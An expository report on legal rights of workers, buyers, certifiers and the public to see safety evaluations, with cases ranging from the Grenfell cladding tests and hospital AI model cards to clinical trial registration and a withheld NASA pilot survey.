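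3M, Colgate and Borden all refused the union's request. 3M told the union to rely on the company to safeguard its employees' health. Colgate complained of the burden and compared the request to a fishing expedition, and Borden argued that the list would reveal trade secrets. The NLRB ruled against all three in 1982, and the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals upheld its orders in *Oil, Chemical & Atomic Workers Local Union No. 6-418 v. NLRB* (1983).

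The court held that a union does not have to wait for an illness or a dispute before it asks, and that workers should not have to depend on their employer's good intentions. It also held that the cost of finding the records did not justify a blanket refusal, since the two sides could negotiate over who would pay. The companies had to hand over the health data, without details that would identify individuals, and the names of all substances that were not trade secrets.

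At 3M, only a tiny fraction of the names were secret. The court required the companies to bargain over conditions for disclosing the secret names. It expected that a company would probably break the law if it still refused under conditions that protected its secret. If nobody could devise such conditions, the NLRB might have to allow the refusal. The court did not grant the unions the ruling they wanted, that they were entitled to the names before bargaining began.

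This compromise has drawbacks. The 3M branch sent its request in October 1977 and won in June 1983, but it still had to negotiate for the secret names. In a law review note from the 1980s, since posted online, Gevertz (2017) argued that the court's approach could unduly limit access to information and the scope of bargaining. OSHA's early rule on chemical hazard information had a similar problem. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United Steelworkers of Am., AFL-CIO-CLC v. Auchter*, an appeals court found that the rule defined trade secrets too broadly and protected manufacturers more than state law did.

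The employer's duty to bargain is the American rule that comes closest to covering the Saranac mouse experiments, because union branches at 3M and Colgate asked for this kind of study and the court agreed that it was relevant. But the duty applies only if a union asks, and most American private-sector workers have no union.

### Britain's safety representatives

In Britain, a trade union that an employer recognises can appoint safety representatives from among the staff. Regulation 7 of the *Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977* lets these representatives inspect and copy any document about the workplace that health and safety law requires the employer to keep, except the health records of identifiable people. The employer must also make available any information it has that they need in that role, whether or not the law required it to record that information.

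The right to documents covers risk assessments, because an employer with five or more staff must record their significant findings. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, has a code of practice on the wider right to information. The code lists technical information about hazards, including information from consultants, designers and suppliers, and the results of any measurements taken to check that precautions work. The employer does not have to obtain information it does not have, or repackage what it has for the representatives.

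A representative first gives the employer reasonable notice. The regulations set no number of days, and *Inspection of Documents letter two*, a model letter from GMB, one of Britain's largest unions, leaves a blank for the representative to fill in. The employer can withhold information if disclosing it would harm national security or break another law, if it concerns an individual who has not consented, or if the employer obtained it for a legal case.

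It can also refuse if disclosure would cause "substantial injury" to the business, but only for reasons other than the information's effect on health, safety or welfare. This wording protects a secret formula, but does not seem to protect a study that threatens the business only by showing that its product is dangerous. An asbestos company could therefore hardly have used this exception to hide the mouse tumours. The exception for legal cases is more worrying, because a company facing claims from sick workers could commission its research through its lawyers.

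Enforcement is the weak point. Representatives can complain to an employment tribunal if the employer refuses them paid time off, but the regulations don't let them do so if the employer refuses them a document. *Worker consultation*, the HSE's instructions to inspectors, advises them to avoid being drawn into industrial relations disputes, which the HSE expects employers and unions to settle through the usual channels. A refusal to hand over a risk assessment can easily look like such a dispute.

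### The European framework directive

The European Union's 1989 framework directive on safety at work made access to risk assessments a general right. Member states had to write the directive into national law by the end of 1992. Every employer must have an assessment of the risks to its workers. Safety representatives, and any workers with specific safety duties, must have access to that assessment, accident records and information from the safety inspectorate. They can also appeal to the authorities if they think the employer's precautions are inadequate.

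The directive covers almost all employers, whereas the American rule on hazard analyses covers only plants that hold large enough quantities of certain toxic, reactive or flammable chemicals. National law determines how access under the directive works in practice. The directive would not necessarily have revealed the Saranac results either, because it gives workers a right to the employer's own assessment, and they would see a laboratory study only if the employer had taken it into account.

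The directive also requires employers to consult workers before introducing new technology. Britain added this duty to its 1977 regulations in 1992 and has kept it since leaving the EU. According to older official guidance reproduced by the prison officers' union, the POA, employers must tell representatives what they propose, give them time to respond and take account of the response before deciding.

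### Software that manages workers

Employers increasingly use software, some of it based on AI, to assign shifts, measure speed, set pay and decide whom to dismiss. The EU's most specific disclosure duty in this area applies to app-based work platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo. About 43 million people in the EU work through such platforms.

Under EU data protection law, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The assessment describes the system, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and safeguards. Companies do not normally have to show it to the people concerned. However, the Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires platforms to ask workers and their representatives for their views while preparing the assessment, and to give the representatives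 the finished version.

Platforms must give the assessment to workers' representatives without being asked. They must also review how their automated decisions affect workers at least every two years and share the results with the representatives. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must normally pay for an expert to help the representatives understand the system. Workers without representatives are entitled to information about the software but not to the assessment.

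Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass the laws the directive requires, and most missed the deadline. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) lists three, Estonia, Italy and Slovakia, that had done so by late November. Lithuania also met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report based on a count by the news site EUobserver. About ten more states had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status.

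Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November, and France's labour minister had admitted that her country would be late. Poland published a bill in August that goes well beyond the EU minimum, according to Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026). Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute warned in Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) that Czechia might use the new law to weaken protections for other workers.

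A directive binds governments and cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, so until Germany passes a law, delivery riders' representatives there cannot use the directive to demand an assessment from a platform. The European Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a whistleblower directive.

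The EU's AI Act covers more employers but requires less disclosure. An employer that plans to use a high-risk AI system at work must first inform the affected workers and their representatives, but does not have to give them any test results or risk assessment. High-risk systems include many tools for hiring, promotion, dismissal and monitoring. The duty to inform was due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027.

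European unions want more than this. According to Info.sk's *AI sa zneužíva na kontrolu zamestnancov, varujú európske odbory*, Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation told members of the European Parliament in April 2026 that employers should have to assess the risks of AI before using it and give unions access to the relevant data.

British law may require an impact assessment for a system like Amazon's Atlas, but it gives unions no general right to read one. Documents from Amazon's legal case with the Canadian union Unifor described Atlas as an AI-assisted system that scored warehouses from 100 to 900 for their risk of labour disruption. Its accuracy is unknown. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Accused of Using AI to Predict Which Warehouses May Unionise* reports that two British sites were in the highest-risk group, and that the union GMB demanded that Amazon explain how it assesses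 such risks. Amazon replied that Atlas did not track individuals and was not currently in use in Britain.

American unions rely mostly on bargaining. Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) reports that when the union federation AFL-CIO surveyed more than 1,200 workers, 94 per cent wanted to know if AI was monitoring them, but only 7 per cent said their employer had disclosed such monitoring. Some of the other employers may have had none to disclose. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu, 2026) notes that some state and local rules now require companies to reveal when they use AI in hiring or layoffs. The nurses' union has also persuaded some hospitals to negotiate over the AI systems they use.

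Hospital workers in Ontario had less success. Their union, negotiating for 14,000 of them, asked for advance notice of any AI that hospitals expected to use. Global News' *Ontario public-sector unions push province for workplace AI safeguards* reports that an arbitration board refused the request in August. The board found that the existing contract already covered technological change, and that hospitals could hardly comply because AI is everywhere in high-tech equipment and suppliers often guard it as intellectual property. If the board was right, a right to information from the employer is not enough, because a hospital can pass on only what the supplier has disclosed.

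## Telling customers and certifiers who rely on the product

Few laws entitle hospitals or other buyers to a manufacturer's test reports. Liability law sometimes gives buyers a right to a warning, but anything more usually depends on what the seller agrees to show them.

### The duty to warn

In American law, a well-made product is still defective if the seller failed to give a reasonable warning that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A leading case on what sellers should foresee is *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), in which the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld a verdict against several manufacturers of asbestos insulation, including Johns-Manville. Clarence Borel had installed insulation from 1936 to 1969 and developed asbestosis and a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The court held the manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert, so they had to keep up with research and test their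 own products, a stricter duty than section 8(e) of TSCA imposes. They also had to warn Borel himself, even though the contractors he worked for had bought the insulation.

With prescription drugs, however, the manufacturer normally warns the doctor, who decides what to tell the patient. A court might apply the same reasoning to software that advises doctors.

The duty can continue after sale if the four conditions in the *Restatement* are met, and telling only dealers may not satisfy it. General Motors discovered that the power brakes on some 1953 Buicks could fail suddenly. It told its dealers to repair the cars that came in but did not tell the owners. After one owner's brakes failed, a garage employee forgot they were faulty, drove the car and crushed a mechanic's leg. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), Michigan's highest court held that the company should have warned the owners.

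A seller that believes its product is safe may never warn anyone, so a builder comparing two panels, or a certifier who has to vouch for one, needs the evaluation results themselves.

A new EU directive on product liability will give people injured by a product a better chance of seeing its safety evaluations. It covers software as well as physical goods, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a hospital that bought faulty software could not use the directive to see the evaluations.

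### Showing only the good results

Selective disclosure means showing people the favourable tests and withholding the unfavourable ones, even though every document the buyer sees may be accurate. If a panel passes a fire test only 30 per cent of the time, a manufacturer that runs the test five times has an 83 per cent chance of at least one pass. A certifier shown only a passing report learns very little, because a bad panel would produce one nearly as often as a good panel.

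English and American law often let a commercial seller stay silent about a fault, but not tell half the truth. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an accurate statement can be fraudulent if the speaker knows that what it leaves out makes it materially misleading. English law has a similar rule, and it also requires a seller to correct a statement that becomes untrue before the sale. In *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), a doctor selling his practice truthfully said in January that it brought in £2,000 a year. He then fell ill, and by the time the buyers signed in May almost all the patients had gone. The Court of Appeal let the buyers cancel the contract. Buyers can rarely use these rules before something goes wrong, because they don't know that an undisclosed test exists.

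### Arconic and Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread to the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. Contractors had recently covered the tower in Reynobond 55 PE, a panel made by the French subsidiary of Arconic, an American metals company. The panel had two thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (September 2024), Arconic sold the material to a fabricator, which made it into cassettes and sold them to Harley, the cladding contractor. Cassettes are panels folded at the edges into shallow trays that hang on rails; the alternative was to rivet flat panels to the frame.

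By early 2005, Arconic had fire test results for both the riveted and cassette forms of its panel. The riveted form, in Test 5A, reached class B on the European scale, which runs from A1 (materials that do not burn) down to F. The cassette form, in Test 5B, did much worse, with a result corresponding to class E. The difference mattered in Britain, where official guidance accepted either class B or a British rating called Class 0 as the minimum for tall buildings.

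Arconic then sought a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private body that assesses construction products. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 24* reports that the contract required Arconic to give the BBA "all test data", but the company supplied Test 5A and not Test 5B. To support the Class 0 rating, it supplied a test on a different version of the panel, which had a fire-retardant core, according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recap module two*.

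The BBA issued the certificate on 14 January 2008, with a diagram showing both ways of fixing the panel. Rydon Maintenance, the main contractor, pointed out in its *Phase 2 Module 2 Opening Submissions* that the certificate gave cassettes class B although the BBA had never assessed them. Rydon had an interest in blaming others, but the Inquiry also found that the certificate was misleading about cassettes.

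Claude Schmidt, the head of Arconic's French company, told the Inquiry that "deliberate" was too strong a word for the omission and that the BBA had never asked about the test during its audits. But he accepted that supplying only the riveted result could be seen as a misleading half-truth.

Some of Arconic's staff understood the danger. In 2007 a senior employee speculated in writing that a fire in a tower clad with the material could kill 60 to 70 people. When a salesperson in Spain asked about the fire rating, the technical manager, Claude Wehrle, replied that cassettes could not achieve class B and that they had to keep this "VERY CONFIDENTIAL".

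Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested* reports that the cassette failed badly again in 2011. In November 2013 it got an E and the riveted panel got only a C. In January 2014 Arconic formally classified both as E, and it told its sales teams to stop using the B rating from February. Yet in April its British salesperson sent Harley the 2008 certificate, which relied on the B rating, to support the panel's use on Grenfell Tower, but did not mention the change. Harley passed the certificate to Rydon and to the architects, Studio E.

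The Inquiry concluded that "systematic dishonesty" by the companies that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation was a very significant reason why the tower had combustible materials on its walls. Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell's deadly cladding* reports that the Inquiry found Arconic had set out to exploit what the company saw as weak regulation in Britain, and that Wehrle, who declined to give evidence, had acted "deliberately and dishonestly". The Inquiry also blamed the BBA's incompetence for much of Arconic's success in misleading the market.

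Arconic denies misleading any certifier or customer, and says it sold sheet material that was legal in Britain. The Inquiry accepted that Arconic did not itself cut or shape the panels for the tower. But the fire tests and the certificate all concerned finished panels, and the Inquiry found no evidence that anyone had tested the sheets, as they left the factory, to British or European standards.

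It is hard to see how the BBA could have given cassettes class B if it had read Test 5B. It is less certain that the result would have kept the panels off the tower, since the Inquiry also criticised the architects and contractors for failing to check properly whether the materials were suitable.

### Full test histories and Britain's reforms

The Inquiry recommended that a new construction regulator take over certifying products. Each certificate would include all the test results that supported it. Manufacturers would have to give the regulator a product's full testing history and tell it about anything that might affect the product's performance. They would also have to give copies of the test results that supported their claims about fire performance to anyone who asked.

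Under these recommendations, the regulator would receive more test results than customers would. A contractor who asked Arconic for the results supporting its claims would have received Test 5A but not Test 5B, which supported none of those claims. The regulator would have received both, and buyers would have depended on the regulator to act on them.

The government said in February 2025 that it would create a single regulator but would not let it issue certificates, because that would create a conflict of interest. Private certifiers will therefore remain, but the government plans to require them to be licensed. The housing ministry published detailed proposals a year later in its *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026). According to *Construction Products Reform White Paper published*, a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG, manufacturers that use a certifier would have to disclose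 when they have run tests and share anything that might affect a certificate's validity. The regulator could also demand any relevant test information for any product. These powers and duties would cover Test 5B and the 2014 reclassification, so the proposals as written would meet most of what the Inquiry wanted.

None of these duties was law by late 2026. The consultation on the White Paper closed on 20 May, and the building-control company SOCOTEC said the industry was still waiting for further detail after that. BCLP's *Key takeaways from the third Grenfell progress report* gives the government's timetable as legislation between 2027 and 2029, with the first changes taking effect from 2028 or 2029, more than ten years after the fire. Until then, a certifier's right to a manufacturer's bad results depends largely on contracts like the one Arconic ignored.

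### Predictive tools in hospital records

The software American hospitals use for patient records often includes predictive tools, such as alerts for possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A developer's own validation can be a poor guide to how well such a tool works elsewhere. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested an alert made by Epic, a large records company, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. They measured how often the tool scored a random stay with sepsis higher than a random stay without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic's documents gave 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the tool missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases and still raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays. Epic objected that hospitals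 are supposed to tune the tool to their own patients before using it, which the researchers had not done.

A federal rule known as HTI-1 soon required developers to show hospitals much more about such tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, 2024), which runs the certification of records software, published it in January 2024. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments.

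The rule covered software that learns relationships from training data and uses them to make predictions or recommendations. From the start of 2025, a developer that supplied such a tool as part of certified software had to give users 31 "source attributes", a set often called a model card. These included who built and funded the tool, its purpose, which uses were out of scope, its training data, and how the developer had validated it and would maintain it. Developers had to present the attributes in plain language, in the software or through a link (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024). They also had to manage the tool's risks.

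HTI-1 required disclosure but not new testing. If nobody had validated a tool on patients from outside the developer's own data, the software only had to display a notice that validation results were not available. That was still useful to a hospital, which could then test the tool itself or choose another.

In December 2025 ONC proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would withdraw the model cards along with many other requirements. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that ONC received more than 6,400 comments, and that the American Hospital Association asked it to keep the requirements for predictive tools unchanged. ONC had planned to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule removed only 14, but it still abolished the model cards and the risk management duty. It came out on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December.

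ONC mainly argued that the model cards were of little use in clinical practice. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, developers had reported that most clinical users did not engage with them. ONC also thought that compliance costs deterred investment, and that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination were better ways to deal with unsafe algorithms. The health department estimated that HTI-5 would save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers all the cuts and does not separate out the cost of the model cards.

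The evidence that few clinicians read the cards came from the companies that had to produce them, but it is easy to believe, since a nurse on a night shift has no time to study a tool's training data. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a critical blog post, notes that a large majority of commenters opposed the change, and that some of them named other readers of the cards, the hospital staff who choose software and oversee its safety. The point about these other readers seems to me the stronger argument.

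Tower residents do not read fire certificates either, and they depend on someone else having read them properly. Many predictive tools also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves the anti-discrimination rule as the main federal protection.

Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, and large hospital groups may well get it, but smaller ones have less bargaining power. Hospitals and clinicians objected that the change leaves them to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). They also have little reason to expect cheaper software, because ONC's own analysis assumes that developers will invest the savings rather than cut prices, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward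 Course* (2026). ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of 2026.

### What a buyer can ask for

A buyer should ask for every test of the product, including any that failed or that the manufacturer stopped early. Arconic's contract with the BBA shows that a general disclosure clause may not be enough, since the company ignored it and later pointed out that nobody had asked about the test. A buyer should therefore ask for a dated list of all tests, a signed statement that the list is complete, and permission to check it with the laboratories. A seller can still lie, but a false answer to a direct question is much easier to prove in court than a misleading silence.

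The buyer then has to check that the tested version is the one on offer. Harley was buying cassettes with a polyethylene core, while the class B result was for riveted panels and the Class 0 rating depended on a fire-retardant core. Kingspan, which the Inquiry also criticised, relied for years on a 2005 fire test to sell its K15 insulation, although it had since changed the product and the new version had performed disastrously in later tests. With software, the buyer should compare the version number, the alert threshold and the kind of patients in the validation data. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to ask for them again with every update.

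A contract needs a separate clause for later test results, because a certificate can stay in circulation after the manufacturer has stopped believing it. The clause can require the seller to send a named person any new test result that contradicts or weakens an earlier one, within a fixed number of days, for as long as the product is in use. Such a clause in Harley's supply chain would have covered the January 2014 reclassification.

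Buyers can also keep their own records of how a product performs. Medicare is testing AI tools from six companies that help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months it sent compliance demands to four of the companies over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84 per cent after clinician review. Medicare did not announce any of this, and the public learned of it in October 2026 because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had sued for the records.

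## Publishing results to everyone affected

A hospital can write a disclosure clause into a purchase contract, but patients, airline passengers and shoppers buying sprayed fruit cannot bargain with the companies whose products they use, so they depend on publication. The United States requires publication for most trials of medicines, and the European Union requires it for the studies behind new foods and pesticides. Anyone can ask a public agency for a safety study it holds, though the agency may refuse.

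### Registering a trial before anyone knows the result

In the 1990s the drug company SmithKline Beecham, now GSK, tested the antidepressant paroxetine on adolescents. The drug did no better than a placebo on any of the eight outcomes listed in the trial's protocol. In 1998 the company's staff advised that it would be commercially unacceptable to say so. The 2001 journal article instead emphasised other measures, on which paroxetine looked better, and called the drug effective. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, first published by Undark, reports that the company also concealed evidence that paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts. The US drug regulator, the FDA, later required the makers of certain antidepressants, including paroxetine, to put its strongest warning about this risk on the label.

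Registration makes this kind of selection easier to catch. The sponsor, meaning the company, university or hospital responsible for a trial, lists the trial and its planned outcomes in a public database. In the United States this is ClinicalTrials.gov, run by the National Library of Medicine. Anyone can compare the outcomes in a journal article with those in the database, which keeps dated copies of earlier versions. If the sponsor never publishes, the trial still has an entry, so outsiders can see that a result is missing.

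American law allows the sponsor to register a trial up to 21 days after the first participant enrols, according to eCFR's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016). Leading medical journals are stricter, and since 2005 their editors' committee has refused to consider a trial unless the sponsor registered it by the time the first participant enrolled. American law also exempts phase 1 trials, which are small early studies mainly of safety and dose, so a sponsor can keep some of the first evidence of harm in humans private.

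### When the results are due

Results are due one year after the primary completion date, when researchers examine or treat the last participant for the trial's main outcome. The sponsor must report every main and secondary outcome in the protocol, all serious adverse events and deaths from any cause, and any other adverse event that affected more than 5 per cent of a group. A company in SmithKline Beecham's position could not comply by reporting only the measures that favoured its drug.

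The sponsor can delay publication if it certifies before the deadline that it wants the drug approved. For a drug that the FDA has never approved, the sponsor need only say that it is still developing the drug and may seek approval. The results are then due 30 days after approval or two years after the certification, whichever comes first. The same two-year limit applies to a manufacturer seeking a new use for an approved drug, but the 30 days also start if the FDA refuses. The National Institutes of Health can grant further extensions for good cause. A company can therefore legally keep a disappointing result out of the register for three years after the trial's primary completion date, and longer with an extension.

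The FADOI Foundation, a medical research body in Rome, ran a trial that came under the American rules. A foreign trial can come under them if, for example, the drug was made in the United States and exported for the study. MedPath, a clinical trials news site, gives the early dates, and FDA correspondence gives the date of the formal notice.

| Date | What happened | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|
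| December 2019 | The trial reached its primary completion date | The year began |
| December 2020 | The foundation had not submitted results | The results were due |
| September 2023 | The FDA asked the foundation to review its records and submit the results | Two years and nine months late |
| 19 December 2024 | The FDA sent a notice of noncompliance | 30 days to submit, or risk a fine |
| 30 September 2025 | The FDA closed the case | Up to four years and nine months late |

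Even if the foundation had certified a delay on the last possible day in December 2020, its results would have been due by December 2022, nine months before the FDA's first letter. According to FDA training slides, the foundation could have faced fines of up to $10,000 a day once the 30 days had passed. From late January to the end of September 2025, those fines could have reached about $2.5 million, but the FDA did not fine the foundation.

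### How many sponsors comply

The FDA has never fined anyone for missing results. By April 2026, it had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. Independent researchers estimate that the agency could have collected more than $120 billion in fines, according to the Undark article.

In an internal analysis, the FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6 per cent of the trials that were very likely to be covered and past their deadline. On 30 March it emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. An independent tracker puts the missing share at 21.5 per cent. The two figures differ partly because the FDA has to read a trial's files to tell whether the law applies, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*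 (2026), by the campaign group TranspariMED. Late results are more common than missing ones. One analysis cited by Undark found that as many as 59 per cent of covered trials missed the deadline.

Sponsors usually respond when the FDA sends them a formal notice. Acceleron, the first company to receive one, submitted its results within a day, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Notice Threatens Second Sponsor with Heavy Fines*. Others were slower. For example, the FDA sent the drug company Mezzion a notice in March 2025 and closed the case the following January. By July 2026 it had closed seven of the eight cases, according to the table in the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov*. But a sponsor that ignores the law is very unlikely to receive a notice.

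TranspariMED, which had proposed the mass email, expects it to bring in hundreds of missing results because similar reminders worked in Europe. Christopher Morten, a law professor at New York University who helped to petition the FDA for fines, worried that the effort might be more symbolic than substantive. The agency has not said whether it will send another mass email, but in October it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

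Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. That is probably true of some, but much of the gap has more ordinary causes, which still leave patients without results they need. Companies drop a drug for commercial reasons, and academics change jobs or see little reward in writing up a treatment that failed.

### The FDA's letters declining approval

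When the FDA decides it cannot approve a drug as it stands, it sends the company a complete response letter that describes the problems and often suggests fixes. For many years the agency treated these letters as confidential, so investors and patients had to rely on the company's account.

In a 2015 *BMJ* study, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared the agency's letters declining to approve new drugs with the companies' press releases. They divided all 61 letters sent between August 2008 and June 2013 into 687 statements and found 93 of the statements, or 14 per cent, in the press releases. Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and for another 13 the press release matched nothing in the letter.

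Companies cannot fit every FDA query about a factory into a press release, so the 14 per cent figure by itself exaggerates how much they hid. The serious omissions are better evidence. The FDA asked for a new trial of safety or efficacy in 32 letters, and only 19 of the companies said so. In seven letters the FDA reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned this.

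Companies disclosed even less when the FDA refused to review an application. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 refusals and found that companies had announced only 16 of them and 5 per cent of the agency's reasons.

In July 2025 the FDA began publishing its complete response letters, starting with more than 200 about drugs it had since approved. It cited the *BMJ* study as a reason and first removed trade secrets and confidential commercial information. That September it added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release future letters promptly after sending them. BioSpace's *Published FDA rejections point to manufacturing, data gaps as key stumbling blocks* (2026) reports that the collection had grown to nearly 350 by the following spring, and that analysts at the investment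 bank Jefferies traced more than half of the rejections to manufacturing concerns. Other companies can now learn from these problems, which they could not do when only the recipient had each letter.

Drug companies soon objected to the policy. In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company, arguing that the agency had left competitively sensitive details in several letters. It claimed that one letter gave competitors a roadmap to approval. The firm asked the FDA to warn manufacturers before publishing a letter and give them ten days to object. Capricor, a biotechnology company, had already complained that the agency published its letter without notice and misinterpreted its data.

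Publishing the FDA's rejection letters also raises a legal problem, because the agency's own regulations treat the existence of an unannounced application as confidential, and a letter declining that application reveals it. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* (2026), did not see how the agency could reconcile publication with those regulations.

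The FDA stopped releasing drug rejection letters after the petition and confirmed the pause in July, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. Days later it posted 14 more. It appeared to have paused again by 12 November, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026). The agency had planned to propose a rule in October to give the releases a firmer basis, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, and Makary had asked Congress for explicit authority before he left in May. Without a rule or that authority, the agency can choose whether to publish, as EPA could when it let its chemical notices lapse.

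### Food and pesticide studies in the European Union

The EU's rules grew out of a dispute over glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks in the food chain, relied partly on manufacturers' unpublished studies to review the chemical. Members of the European Parliament asked to see the cancer studies, and EFSA refused, citing the companies' commercial interests. More than a million people signed a petition that called, among other things, for changes to how the EU approves pesticides. In March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled EFSA's refusal because the studies concerned emissions into the environment, so the public interest in disclosure outweighed the companies' commercial interests.

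That June the EU adopted Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since 27 March 2021. It makes publication the default for studies that support applications to EFSA, including those for pesticides, food additives and genetically modified crops. EFSA publishes the studies early in its review, without waiting for a request, and asks the public whether other relevant evidence exists. Companies can claim confidentiality only for listed types of information, such as manufacturing processes.

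Publishing the studies in an application would not reveal the ones a company left out, so the regulation also requires companies to notify EFSA of each study they commission to support an application. They must give the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the start and planned completion dates. Laboratories in the EU must notify EFSA of the same study separately, so the agency can compare the two lists. If a company leaves a notified study out of its application and cannot justify the omission, the application is invalid. The company can reapply with the missing study, but EFSA then waits six months before checking whether the new application is valid. A similar wait follows if the company relies on a study it failed to notify.

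This is a stronger deterrent than the American threat of fines, because EFSA does not have to sue anyone and the company loses time on the market. A similar rule for building products would have put Arconic's failed fire test on a list held by the certifier.

The rule has two gaps. EFSA publishes the notifications only after it has received an application, so if a company gets a bad result and abandons the product, the public may never learn that the study took place. The duty also covers only studies meant to support an EU application. In 2023 the researchers Axel Mie and Christina Rudén reported in *Environmental Health* that companies had given American regulators 35 studies of pesticides' effects on developing brains but had not given nine of them to European regulators. Most of these studies predated the regulation, but a company could still argue that it did not need to notify a study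 it ran only for the American market.

### Asking a public agency for its records

Where no law requires publication, people can request evaluations that a government agency holds. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason, and the agency normally has 20 working days to decide. The act covers raw data as well as finished reports. It also covers companies' studies once an agency has them, with exemptions for material such as confidential commercial information. Britain and the EU have similar laws. An agency can refuse a request, or take so long that the requester has to go to court, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation did over Medicare's AI trial.

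NASA, the American space agency, also researches aviation safety. From 2001 to 2004 its contractor telephoned thousands of airline and private pilots and asked how often they had recently experienced events such as near collisions, bird strikes, equipment failures and aircraft straying onto runways. The Associated Press put the total at roughly 24,000 interviews. Existing government systems depended largely on people choosing to report such events, while NASA sampled pilots and asked them all the same questions. About four in five of the pilots contacted agreed to take part. The project cost about $11 million, and NASA ended it without publishing the results.

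Rita Beamish, an Associated Press reporter, spent more than a year trying to get the data from NASA. In the final refusal, Thomas Luedtke, a senior NASA official, wrote that release could materially affect "the public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of" the airlines and aviation companies whose pilots had taken part. A person familiar with the results told the news agency that they showed at least twice as many bird strikes, near collisions and runway incidents as other government systems did. NASA had also told its contractor to delete its copies of the data.

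The story appeared on 22 October 2007, and NASA dropped its order to delete the data. At a congressional hearing nine days later, the agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, disowned the reason Luedtke had given and promised to release the data once staff had removed anything that could identify a pilot or an airline. Griffin also doubted the survey's methods, which was a better objection. For example, both crews in a near collision might report it, and an analyst who did not allow for that would count it twice. But doubts about the method are a reason to publish the method along with the data.

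On 31 December NASA posted about 16,000 pages of redacted survey responses with no analysis and little explanation of the codes, in a format that made the data hard to sort. Griffin told reporters that the travelling public had little reason to care about the contents. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the survey's design was appropriate but that sampling and other problems complicated the analysis. Passengers never received a reliable estimate of how often near collisions happened.

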